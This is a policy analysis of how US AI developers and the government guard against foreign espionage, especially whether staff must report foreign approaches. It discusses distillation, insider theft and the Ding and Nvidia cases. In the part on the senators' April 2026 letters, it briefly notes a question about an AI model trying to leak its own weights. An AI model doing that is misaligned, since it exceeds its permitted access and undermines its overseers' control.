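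The FBI's figure works out at about 27 people per field office, and the task forces are meant to build ties with local businesses. If the figure reflects capacity to handle such calls, someone should probably phone back fairly soon. But both accounts could be largely true, because the FBI may have added police officers and other agencies' staff to its task forces while its own squads shrank. In that case the start-up might get a prompt, friendly call from someone who has no analyst to review the screenshots.

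Even with more staff, the FBI would have the same reasons for secrecy and would not give the company a fuller answer. The company should therefore warn its employees and stop dealing with the consultancy without waiting for a reply.

Outsiders have few ways to judge which account is closer to the truth. According to Lucas (2026) in *FBI teams that investigate foreign espionage hit by cuts, NPR finds*, a missed theft of technology just continues, while a missed terrorist plot usually ends in a visible attack. Patel told Congress that the FBI had arrested more Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean spies under him than ever before, but NPR could not verify this. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that she would rather know how many people the government had expelled and how many networks investigators had exposed.

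None of these figures counts tips from companies. Christopher Wray's 2022 figure of 2,000 investigations does not show how many began with a company's call, and the staffing figures do not show how many companies call. The FBI's figures also don't show how often agents act on what callers tell them or how long callers usually wait. Cleared firms can at least see from DCSA's totals that roughly one report in eight leads to an identified incident.

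## Government outreach aimed at AI developers

Since October 2024, the White House and the security agencies have issued several documents on protecting American AI from foreign powers. They mostly cover hackers and rivals who copy models, and give little guidance on what a researcher should do if a stranger offers to pay her to explain her work. Warnings about such approaches, including the June 2026 bulletin on false recruiters, went mainly to people with access to classified information. Neither kind of advice is mainly meant for AI researchers without security clearances.

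While Christopher Wray was FBI director, a senior bureau official told reporters that foreign actors wanted American algorithms, computing infrastructure and "even people", according to The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*. The official called talent one of the things adversaries most needed, but gave no examples and said the bureau had not yet brought an AI-related case to court.

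### Hacking, copying and approaches to staff

An AI developer can lose its work through its network, its product or its staff. Hackers can break into the network and take the weights or the code. Others can copy the model by opening accounts, sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. David Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* cites an April 2026 White House statement that foreign entities, mainly in China, were doing this on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Someone who approaches staff may want information that is hard to get in either of those ways, such as which experiments failed and why.

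Security engineers may spot an intrusion in network logs, and the team that monitors customer accounts may spot distillation. But when a researcher gets a private message on LinkedIn, the company learns of it only if she tells someone. Contact reporting can therefore help a lot against approaches to staff but very little against distillation. It may also help against hacking when the hacker starts by befriending an employee.

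### What the directives cover and which are still in force

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Content on approaches to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's national security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Rescinded in June 2026 | Named insider threats, research collaborations and investment schemes as ways foreign states obtain technology |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Administration policy; doesn't bind companies | Mentions talent and insider threats |
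| Executive order on frontier-model security, 2 June 2026 | In force; voluntary for developers | Mentions insider risk, but for models shared with the government |
| National security memorandum NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | In force; directs agencies | Covers theft of models in general |
| Advisory on distillation, 8 September 2026 | Current; advice only | Concerns copying through accounts |

None of them created a duty for uncleared firms to report foreign approaches to staff.

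The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came closest to addressing this subject. In it, President Biden made it government policy to protect the AI work of companies and universities from foreign intelligence services. He also told the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and other agencies to identify where foreign actors could compromise the AI supply chain. Companies could have benefited from these instructions but were not required to do anything.

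President Trump replaced that memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose addressees include the FBI Director and the Director of National Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old document outdated and objected to its "ideological mandates" and to dependence on single vendors, neither of which concerns spying. The new memorandum directs agencies to protect frontier models from theft and distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. It also offers partnerships to "willing" companies to secure their AI against global threats. That wording is broad enough to cover spies who approach researchers, but companies can decline.

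The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the intelligence agencies help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insider threats. Feith still cited the plan as administration policy in the summer of 2026. Because insider threats come from disloyal employees, a developer could follow the plan by restricting access and monitoring file transfers without learning that someone had contacted many of its researchers.

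The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mainly about cyberattacks. It tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry them out, and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages but does not require developers to give the government early access to their models, and expressly rules out a licensing system.

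Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American intellectual property from adversaries among the order's aims. The order's practical measures, however, deal with software flaws, access to models and AI-enabled crime. The reference to insider risk quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) appears in one of the conditions for giving the government access to a model, and does not concern strangers who write to a developer's staff.

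On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of distilling American models (NSA, 2026). To defend against distillation, Feith recommends stronger identity checks on customers, limits on how fast an account can query a model, quick removal of suspect accounts and shared intelligence about resellers. Researchers' reports of odd consulting offers would not help with any of these measures.

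The separation was clear in June 2026, when the Five Eyes countries' domestic security services warned about false recruiters on 3 June and their cyber agencies warned on 22 June that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk. This may be partly because the agencies can offer more help with hacking and copying, by sharing technical signs of an attack for companies to check against their logs. Advice about approaches to people is harder to make specific to AI, because a consulting offer to an AI researcher looks much like one to a chip designer.

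### The hearing of 21 July 2026

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July that the agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology. The hearing covered threats in the 25 years since the September 11 attacks, and AI companies were one of several subjects, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. He wanted the government to "rethink counterintelligence" because it no longer holds all the valuable secrets. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that the targets now include many more private companies. He added that AI could help detect spies by doing kinds of analysis that people can't.

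H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". He blamed the long focus on terrorism after 2001, which took resources away from tracking the spies and researchers China places in American firms. If NPR's sources are right that agents have been moved to immigration and violent crime, counterintelligence is losing resources again.

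The witnesses had all left the government, so they could criticise it freely but may not have known about agencies' secret work. McMaster's complaint was about the government's effort, and Defense One does not mention any of the four proposing that AI companies be required to report approaches.

Defense One pointed out that recent executive orders on quantum computing give the FBI and the intelligence agencies the job of protecting quantum research from foreign spies. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum.

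An AI framework modeled on the quantum orders would make particular agencies responsible for outreach, and Congress could then ask them how many AI companies they had briefed. It would probably not change what companies have to do, because Defense One describes the quantum orders as giving work to agencies. An AI start-up could still ignore the advice, but an agency might contact it before it had a problem.

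### Feith's proposal for graduated help

Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made a more detailed proposal to the same committee. His written testimony is undated, but he describes a power-grid fault on 22 July as recent, so he gave it after the July hearing. He also refers to the economic espionage conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, without mentioning that a judge overturned it in August, which suggests he testified before the ruling, though he may have left it out.

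Feith's argument starts from how quickly a small company can become important, for example when its prototype suddenly works or missile makers find that they need its new material. Chinese intelligence then has every reason to want the technology of a company that few national security officials had reason to know about six months earlier. He calls this point the "counterintelligence threshold".

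The US government has no systematic way of noticing when a company becomes important to national security. According to Feith, officials too often find out because the company wins a defence contract, happens to meet the right official, suffers an intrusion or discovers a disloyal employee, and by then it may be too late. China, he says, actively looks for such companies through investors, recruiters, research partners, suppliers and customers, as well as hackers.

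Feith therefore wants a "graduated private-sector counterintelligence partnership". Once a company crosses the threshold, the government would offer it:

- better threat intelligence
- a named counterintelligence contact
- a voluntary security assessment
- help against cyberattacks
- guidance on insider threats
- help with foreign investors and partners

The company would owe nothing in return at this stage, but it could face stronger obligations if it received classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. Feith says the government should not turn every promising start-up into a classified defence contractor.

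Part of the last stage already exists, since cleared firms must report suspicious contacts. The stage would go further than the present rules if "sensitive contracts" included unclassified work, such as adapting a commercial model for a military office. Feith doesn't say which contracts he means.

The offer of a named contact would fill a gap in NCSC's main guidance for start-ups, which mentions no agency to call about a suspicious investor. Feith says a founder who faces a suspicious approach should know whom to call and get useful help. Getting that help depends on the FBI having staff to respond, and the bureau and NPR's sources disagree about whether it does.

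The threshold is the least developed part of the plan. Feith gives examples of companies that have crossed it but no test for identifying others, and the officials who decide would need to understand fusion, biotechnology and AI well enough to recognise a breakthrough early. He wants the intelligence agencies to lead the work with the FBI and several departments. He does not name NCSC, although the law already makes it responsible for outreach to the private sector.

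Feith asks more of the largest AI developers, whose capabilities he calls strategic national assets. The government would give them classified threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and fast coordination after an incident. In return, they should meet "serious standards" for access to sensitive systems, monitoring, supplier security and incident response. He also wants their security to cover employees' undisclosed affiliations, which is the closest he comes to asking for reports of foreign contacts.

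Under his own principle, a developer that accepts classified intelligence could take on stronger obligations. If those obligations followed the present pattern, they would mainly bind the few cleared employees who read the intelligence, not the researchers who train the next commercial model.

### Binding rules or voluntary ones

The main argument for binding rules is that the public has more at stake than any one company. Feith says the value at risk now includes the returns on hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment, as well as capabilities that could decide a conflict. He argues that no private company can match a foreign state's intelligence service. He wants counterintelligence built into any federal framework for frontier AI, though he doesn't say whether his standards for developers should be law.

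This argument is stronger for contact reporting, because the employer pays for it while much of the benefit goes to other companies. A company that considers only its own gains will probably do less reporting than would be best for the industry. A rule that also applied to its competitors would remove the disadvantage of paying for reporting when they do not.

Advocates of voluntary measures argue that mandatory ones would slow the companies the government wants to protect. The June order followed months of reported debate in the administration between security concerns and the wish not to burden developers, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Some critics thought even the voluntary version went too far. The lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) quotes one who feared that a voluntary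 system would become mandatory, because the government decides which models it covers.

Feith's plan would raise the same worry for such critics, because the government would decide who had crossed the threshold and obligations could follow. But the obligations it puts on start-ups depend on something the company chooses to accept, such as a contract. A start-up that wanted neither contracts nor secrets could accept the advice without any obligations.

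The Cipher Brief's opinion article *An All-of-Society Approach to US Counterintelligence* also makes a case for cooperation, one that has little to do with cost. It supports NCSC's view that the government can't meet the threat alone and calls for partnerships between government, companies and universities. It warns that a new strategy could lead to discrimination against Chinese Americans, as critics said the FBI's China Initiative did, and argues that the strategy should be public so that people can challenge it. A compulsory rule based on nationality would create the same risk at every company it covered.

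The same article has an example that supports monitoring more than reporting. A researcher at a large American company resigned, saying she had to help her family in China. The company then monitored her more closely and found that she had been in regular contact with Chinese government agents and passing them information. Outsiders can't check the case, which is not public and comes from a client of Strider Technologies, a firm that sells intelligence on such threats. If it is accurate, a compulsory reporting rule would probably have done no more good than in the British booklet's agrochemical case.

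Speaking before the House's committee on China on 25 June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, asked how the FBI should deal with a partly Chinese-owned firm that makes a legal bid for a start-up with advanced self-driving technology, according to Domino Theory. If firms had a binding duty to report such bids, the government would learn of them earlier, but the FBI would still have no crime to investigate.

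The voluntary approach looks better for small companies, because a compulsory reporting system would be hard for a 15-person start-up to run and for the government to inspect. The case for a narrow duty to report foreign approaches is stronger for the few largest AI developers. They already have security staff, and officials who call their work a strategic asset have trouble explaining why a machine shop with a clearance must report an approach when these developers need not. However, neither Feith nor the witnesses whose remarks Defense One reported asked Congress for such a duty.

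### How officials use the Linwei Ding case

Officials cite Ding's case most often in this debate. Google hired him in 2019, and he worked on the systems that link thousands of chips into supercomputers for training AI models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to the 2025 indictment, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023.

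Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential backers that he could replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. They also said he had an intern use his badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

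In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft. The Justice Department said he had stolen the material for the benefit of the People's Republic of China (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The FBI publicised the verdict on X (Axios, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*). In April a former CIA officer cited the case to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Macias, 2026, *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*). Feith told a House committee to treat it as a warning and asked what government and industry had learned from it.

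In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the convictions on all seven economic espionage counts and left the theft counts in place, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Unlike ordinary theft of trade secrets, economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria had earlier told prosecutors that the espionage finding was a "real stretch", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

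The timing of Ding's application to a Chinese government-backed talent programme was important to the ruling. The judge looked at what Ding knew or intended from May 2022 to April 2023, and Ding applied later in 2023, after he had finished uploading the files.

On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and went above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

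The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (20 October 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. To restore the espionage verdict, prosecutors must persuade the appeals court that a reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence.

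Officials have kept using the case in the meantime. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department accused Zhisuan of benefiting from the theft of trade secrets, a claim that doesn't depend on the espionage counts. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and denied that China's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

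Ding's espionage convictions were overturned, so it is out of date for speakers to call him a convicted spy for China, at least until the appeals court rules. The case still supports a narrower warning that an employee with wide access can take valuable AI technology for his own business. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* adds that the ruling does not excuse Google's security.

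The Ding case is weak support for contact reporting, although it did involve a foreign company that wanted to hire him. Ding started copying files at about the time of his first known talks with Rongshu, or slightly before, and he hid his ties to both Chinese companies from Google. A reporting rule would at most have given Google clearer grounds to dismiss him if it had found out.

Other people might have reported him. An intern asked to swipe a colleague's badge while he is abroad has seen something odd, even without knowing about China. A rule limited to foreign contacts would not cover that request, but the reporting channel NCSC recommends, which is open to any concern, would. Checks on large file transfers might have caught him sooner, since the uploads went on for almost a year.

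Google lost the same files whether or not Ding meant to help the Chinese government, and lawyers in two courts are still arguing about his intent. A security officer who waited for signs of foreign government involvement before acting on a report would probably have found none while Ding was copying the files.

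## How far uncleared firms have adopted contact reporting

No law requires uncleared AI developers to report when outsiders approach their staff, so any such rule has to come from the companies. Press reports, a securities filing and testimony to Congress show that the largest developers vet applicants, restrict access to their most valuable work, watch their own staff and warn them about spies. None of these sources describes a rule requiring employees to report an approach by an outsider. A company could still have one in its internal policies, and there is hardly any evidence either way about smaller uncleared firms.

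Vetting, access control and monitoring can't replace contact reporting, because none of them tells a company that an outsider has approached its staff.

### How much each kind of evidence can show

A published code of conduct would be the best proof that a company requires staff to report foreign contacts, because anyone can read the wording, but it would not show whether staff comply. Statements in securities filings are also fairly reliable, since investors can sue over false ones, but companies use filings to describe risks and seldom list their rules for employees. A written answer to Congress could establish whether a company has a reporting rule if the question were specific and the answer became public.

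Reporters' unnamed sources can describe things that a company would never publish, but readers can't tell how senior the sources are or what they left out. Reports of hiring and job advertisements are even weaker evidence of contact reporting, because a company that recruits a former CIA officer may want him to write a reporting rule or to oversee physical security.

Each piece of this evidence concerns a single company, so only a survey could show how common contact reporting is among uncleared firms.

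### OpenAI's training and restricted offices

In October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* described OpenAI's security training, citing people familiar with it. Mint's republished version, *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, opens with one of the scenarios OpenAI has given its staff. A spy keeps turning up with a child at a San Francisco playground, befriends a parent who works at OpenAI, and asks about the job while making small talk.

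Company leaders have also warned staff that outsiders may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. In one story trainers tell, a foreign intelligence service sent a blond woman with champagne to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a red-haired woman, then a young man. Staff are also advised not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use laptop privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited the cleaners.

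The article does not say whom an employee should tell about the parent at the playground. This omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI has no reporting rule, since trainers who tell such stories would probably also give staff an address for reports, and a reporter has little reason to print it. Still, the company may invite reports without requiring them.

The simplest kind of rule, such as requiring engineers to report every offer of payment to discuss their company's products, would also miss the playground scenario, because the other parent offers no money. To hear about him, a company would have to ask employees to report any new acquaintance who keeps bringing up work, and employees would again have to judge what counts.

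OpenAI's physical security has received more coverage. *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* (Wilkins) summarises a July 2025 *Financial Times* report. After saying that Chinese AI rivals had targeted it, OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners, cut its computers off from the internet except for approved connections, and limited how many employees could see sensitive projects or enter the places where colleagues discussed them. The company calls these limits "information tenting".

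The *Financial Times* covered the subject again on 24 November 2026. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Public and private meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with the company's plans. OpenAI also hired Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security in August 2025.

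A security chief with that background knows which FBI office to call, so a report that reaches him is more likely to reach the government than one made at a small start-up. His appointment does not show that the firm requires staff to report foreign contacts to him.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its share-offering filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission before its listing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they joined, according to Constantin.

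The statement about false identities is stronger than most risk warnings because it describes something that has already happened. It does not include the number of applicants, whether any were hired, or the name of any country behind them. The applicants could have been North Korean IT workers, but criminals and dishonest job-seekers also use false names.

Vetting helps guard against false applicants, and Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that its vetting is strict. Anthropic also cited access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and the newspaper reported that the company had recruited people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. Monitoring may catch an employee who starts copying files under pressure. But if someone threatens an employee's family, the company can help her before she copies anything only if she reports the threat.

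The measures Anthropic named therefore address the first risk in its filing better than the second. The company may well have a rule for the second risk, since a brief statement to a newspaper is unlikely to cover every policy.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia

Google, OpenAI and other Silicon Valley companies had begun checking staff and applicants more closely by June 2024, according to *FT* (2024), the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's summary of a *Financial Times* report. The report's sources said the companies feared that foreign governments would use compromised workers to access their data and intellectual property. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026 that employees at Google and Anthropic had received spy warnings similar to OpenAI's.

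Constantin reports that Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees can't enter and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These restrictions limit which Meta employees can enter the lab, but they don't cover a stranger's conversation with one of its researchers at a conference.

The evidence on xAI is its lawsuit accusing an engineer who left for OpenAI, another American company, of taking confidential files. Microsoft's cleared staff have reporting duties, but the press accounts used here do not describe its rules for other staff.

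Nvidia announced new measures only after the scandal over its chief executive's relationship with Alice Huang. *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports Jensen Huang's testimony that Nvidia had created a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls. It has also developed software to help detect chip smuggling. The new vice president could one day receive staff reports of foreign contacts, but the announced measures mostly concern where the chips go.

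| Developer | Vetting, access control or monitoring | Warnings to staff about spies | Contact-reporting rule | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fingerprint scanners, restricted areas, hires from the CIA and FBI | Yes, according to unnamed insiders | None mentioned | Mint, Constantin, Wilkins |
| Anthropic | Vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, in its own words | Yes, according to unnamed insiders | None mentioned | Constantin, Mint |
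| Google | Closer checks on staff and applicants by 2024 | Yes, according to unnamed insiders | None mentioned | Vedomosti, Mint |
| Meta | Closed building for its Superintelligence Lab | None mentioned | None mentioned | Constantin |
| Microsoft | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | – |
| Nvidia | New compliance and intelligence posts, board committee | None mentioned | None mentioned | Global Times |
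| xAI | None mentioned, apart from the lawsuit | None mentioned | None mentioned | Mint |

The table draws only on press reports, testimony and Anthropic's filing, not on the companies' codes of conduct, security pages or safety frameworks. A company marked "none mentioned" may therefore have disclosed a rule in one of those documents. The table also leaves out the duties of cleared staff.

### The senators' letters of April 2026

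On 29 April 2026 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. The committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

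Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) has the standard text, with nine questions. The senators asked each company:

- how it vets staff, detects insider threats and monitors people with privileged access
- which insider-threat weaknesses AI companies share, and which remedies matter most
- whether it can protect its model weights from Chinese actors
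- how many people have access to the weights
- how many Chinese nationals it employs, and how many of them have that access
- which roles it closes to Chinese nationals
- whether it would notify the government if a foreign-linked actor took weights or other sensitive information
- whether it would notify the government if one of its own AI models tried to leak them
- what help it wants from Congress

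The senators did not ask whether employees must report approaches, or what a company would do if a stranger asked an employee to leak secrets. A company could mention a reporting rule in answer to the first or second question, but it could also answer both fully by describing background checks and software. The question about notifying the government comes closest, but it applies only when someone may already have reached the information, so it would not cover a consulting offer that a researcher turned down. The senators did ask what a company would do if its AI model tried to leak secrets.

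The senators could have fixed this by also asking any company without a reporting rule for staff to say so and explain why, as they did for companies without a notification policy.

The letter also contains a good argument for contact reporting. The senators cite an April 2025 report that found that the Chinese government intimidates Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI, and that those with relatives or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable. An engineer whose parents are visited by the security services has a strong reason to tell her employer.

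But the senators went on to ask for a count of Chinese nationals with access to the weights and a list of roles closed to them, which could discourage her from reporting the threat. If she thinks she will lose that access by reporting it, she may well say nothing. A company that wants to hear from her would have to promise that she would not lose her job or role just for reporting.

The deadline for replies is unclear. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), which broke the story, gives 20 May, but the text on Banks's website gives 26 May. No replies appear to be public. Some companies may have answered privately, since publishing who can access the weights would help a spy choose whom to approach.

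Banks was still seeking this kind of information in October. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he asked the Pentagon to find out from AI developers what counterintelligence measures they have, which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access. His request suggests that any replies in the spring did not tell him enough. He accepted that the leading companies have internal security programmes but doubted that the companies could deal with the threat alone. He also cited Linwei Ding's January conviction on espionage charges, although a judge had thrown out those counts in August.

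Senator Jim Banks has worked on a provision in the annual defence bill that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. Because the duty would depend on having a contract instead of a clearance, it could apply to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which all won Defense Department contracts in 2025. Its scope would depend largely on how the law defined an insider threat. An employee who refuses a consulting offer and tells her manager is not an insider threat, so a company might still have no duty to pass on her report.

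### Whether anyone has counted

The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a membership body for the intelligence and defence industry, assessed security outside cleared firms in general terms in *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025). In it, INSA's insider-threat subcommittee says awareness is "significantly lower" among small businesses and universities than among government agencies and defence contractors. Many don't see themselves as targets, and few of those that do can afford to defend themselves against a foreign state. Large firms often have staff for this work.

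INSA recommends that the government publish a version of the cleared firms' rulebook for uncleared organisations, with an inspection checklist. It also suggests that one agency, possibly the FBI, take the lead, and that the government help small firms and universities pay for the new requirements.

INSA's security specialists would have had little reason to propose a rulebook if most uncleared firms already followed contact reporting rules. But their paper is an argument, and it gives no sample or count of companies. It names only a few cases, such as Charles Lieber, a Harvard professor whose conviction drew attention to foreign influence in universities. INSA's members include contractors that could gain from more government spending on security, though the paper's claim about small firms is plausible on its own.

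Several of the people journalists quote on this subject also sell security services or software. Randy Watt, whose firm carries out threat assessments for companies, told the *Wall Street Journal* that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there", but gave no basis for the number. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risks, argued that companies check someone's identity and then trust what the person does, so they miss threats that develop over time. His point is a good one, and it also applies to contact reporting, which can show a company that someone is cultivating an employee.

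It is unclear whether anyone has surveyed a random sample of uncleared firms about contact reporting. A useful survey would record whether each company has a written rule, which contacts the rule covers, how many reports staff made in the past year and how many of those the company passed to the FBI. A survey of a security vendor's customers would overstate how common the practice is, because those companies have already decided to spend money on the problem.

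### Employees' reports in the autumn 2026 cases

Three cases in the autumn of 2026 drew technology companies' attention to state espionage. The accounts do not show that an employee's report exposed any of the cases.

OpenAI's security team found the recording device, according to the criminal complaint as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Someone had wrapped the thumb-sized device in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to identify the employee who put it there. The published accounts do not explain why the team looked behind the television. A tip from a colleague is possible, but nothing suggests one.

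Colleagues had a chance to notice something. Camera footage showed the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to use it, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera recorded him checking behind the television. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that he allegedly left a bag elsewhere in the office on 5 October, and that security staff found his wallet, identity card and a second device in it.

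Contact reporting may have had no bearing on the Alfozan case. The charge concerns only illegal recording, and the complaint doesn't say what Alfozan meant to do with any recordings. The attorney general described the case as an attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications, while Alfozan's lawyer denies any foreign involvement. There was no contact to report unless an outsider was involved, and in that case Alfozan was the employee who should have reported it.

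The second case involves Igor D'iu, a Russian national accused of spying on employees of a Palo Alto company that Constantin and Albeu identify as Palantir. No court has yet tried the allegations, which concern what his handlers told him to do and whom he watched. It is unclear whether anyone at Palantir noticed him. Palantir does classified work for the government, so even a prompt report from its staff would be weak evidence about uncleared firms.

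The Nvidia case has the clearest evidence of an unreported contact. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he had not reported his relationship with Alice Huang to Nvidia's board or the government (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He testified that the relationship lasted from late 2024 to early 2026 (The Korea Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, 2026).

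During that time Nvidia had begun to distrust Megaspeed, the customer where she was an executive. Nvidia staff tried to inspect the shipments and, Huang said, "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Tim Teter, the general counsel, put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to in June 2025, and that Huang says he learned of it only later.

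For at least six months, Nvidia's chief executive was in a relationship with an executive of a company that Nvidia's lawyers refused to supply. He didn't know about the ban, if Jensen Huang's own account is right. If he had reported the relationship to Teter or the board, someone at Nvidia could have connected it to the ban. That would have mattered even if Alice Huang had no link to Chinese intelligence, because she worked for a customer that Nvidia suspected of hiding something.

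Lawmakers who heard Teter's closed testimony said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, and that he told Teter about the request. That is the closest thing to an employee's report in the three cases, and Teter was a suitable person to tell. The lawmakers did not say whether he also told Teter about the relationship. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that Jensen Huang had not mentioned the job request when House members interviewed him the day before, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment.

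The attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not decided whether Alice Huang was a spy. Jensen Huang says that he never gave her sensitive information and that he has seen no evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

When Senator John Kennedy asked whether the relationship had raised any red flags, Huang answered, "No red flags." A rule covering only suspicious contacts would have failed because Huang saw nothing suspicious. A cleared employee would have had to report a continuing intimate relationship with a foreign national even if nothing seemed suspicious. An uncleared company could get the same result without asking about nationality by requiring staff to disclose close personal relationships with anyone at a customer or supplier.

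Huang admitted that a separate relationship with an Nvidia executive broke company policy, but Business Today reports no similar admission about Alice Huang. Nvidia's rules may therefore have been clearer about relationships inside the company than outside it, though his testimony alone doesn't prove that. Any such rule also has to specify who receives the chief executive's own reports, and the only sensible choice is the board.

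### Why companies adopt such rules or avoid them

The reasons on record come mostly from former officials and executives, who were talking about security in general and not about contact reporting.

Companies are acting mainly because they have more to lose. Phil Venables, a former Google Cloud security chief who now invests in security companies, told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI firms are bigger targets because so much value is concentrated in a few of them and their models cost so much to train. Government warnings have also had an effect, since the companies that tightened vetting in 2024 did so as US officials voiced concern about Chinese espionage. INSA says awareness outside the cleared world usually comes only after a prominent incident. Nvidia fits that pattern. Huang told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" the company's place in geopolitics.

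Companies often avoid rules because they want to move quickly. Albeu reports that Nuala O'Connor, a former Amazon executive and Homeland Security official, said technology companies widely believe that rules slow them down. This concern has some basis in other areas of security. Stricter access controls and limits on research data could delay new models, according to a *Financial Times* report on hacking described in Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account. The report placed OpenAI and Anthropic at about the third of five levels on a scale by RAND, an American research organisation, which leaves them exposed to the most capable states.

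This objection is much weaker against contact reporting, because an employee can describe an odd conversation in five minutes without delaying a training run. A company that has to choose could reasonably spend most of its money on network defense, but a reporting rule costs so little that it would take hardly any money from that work.

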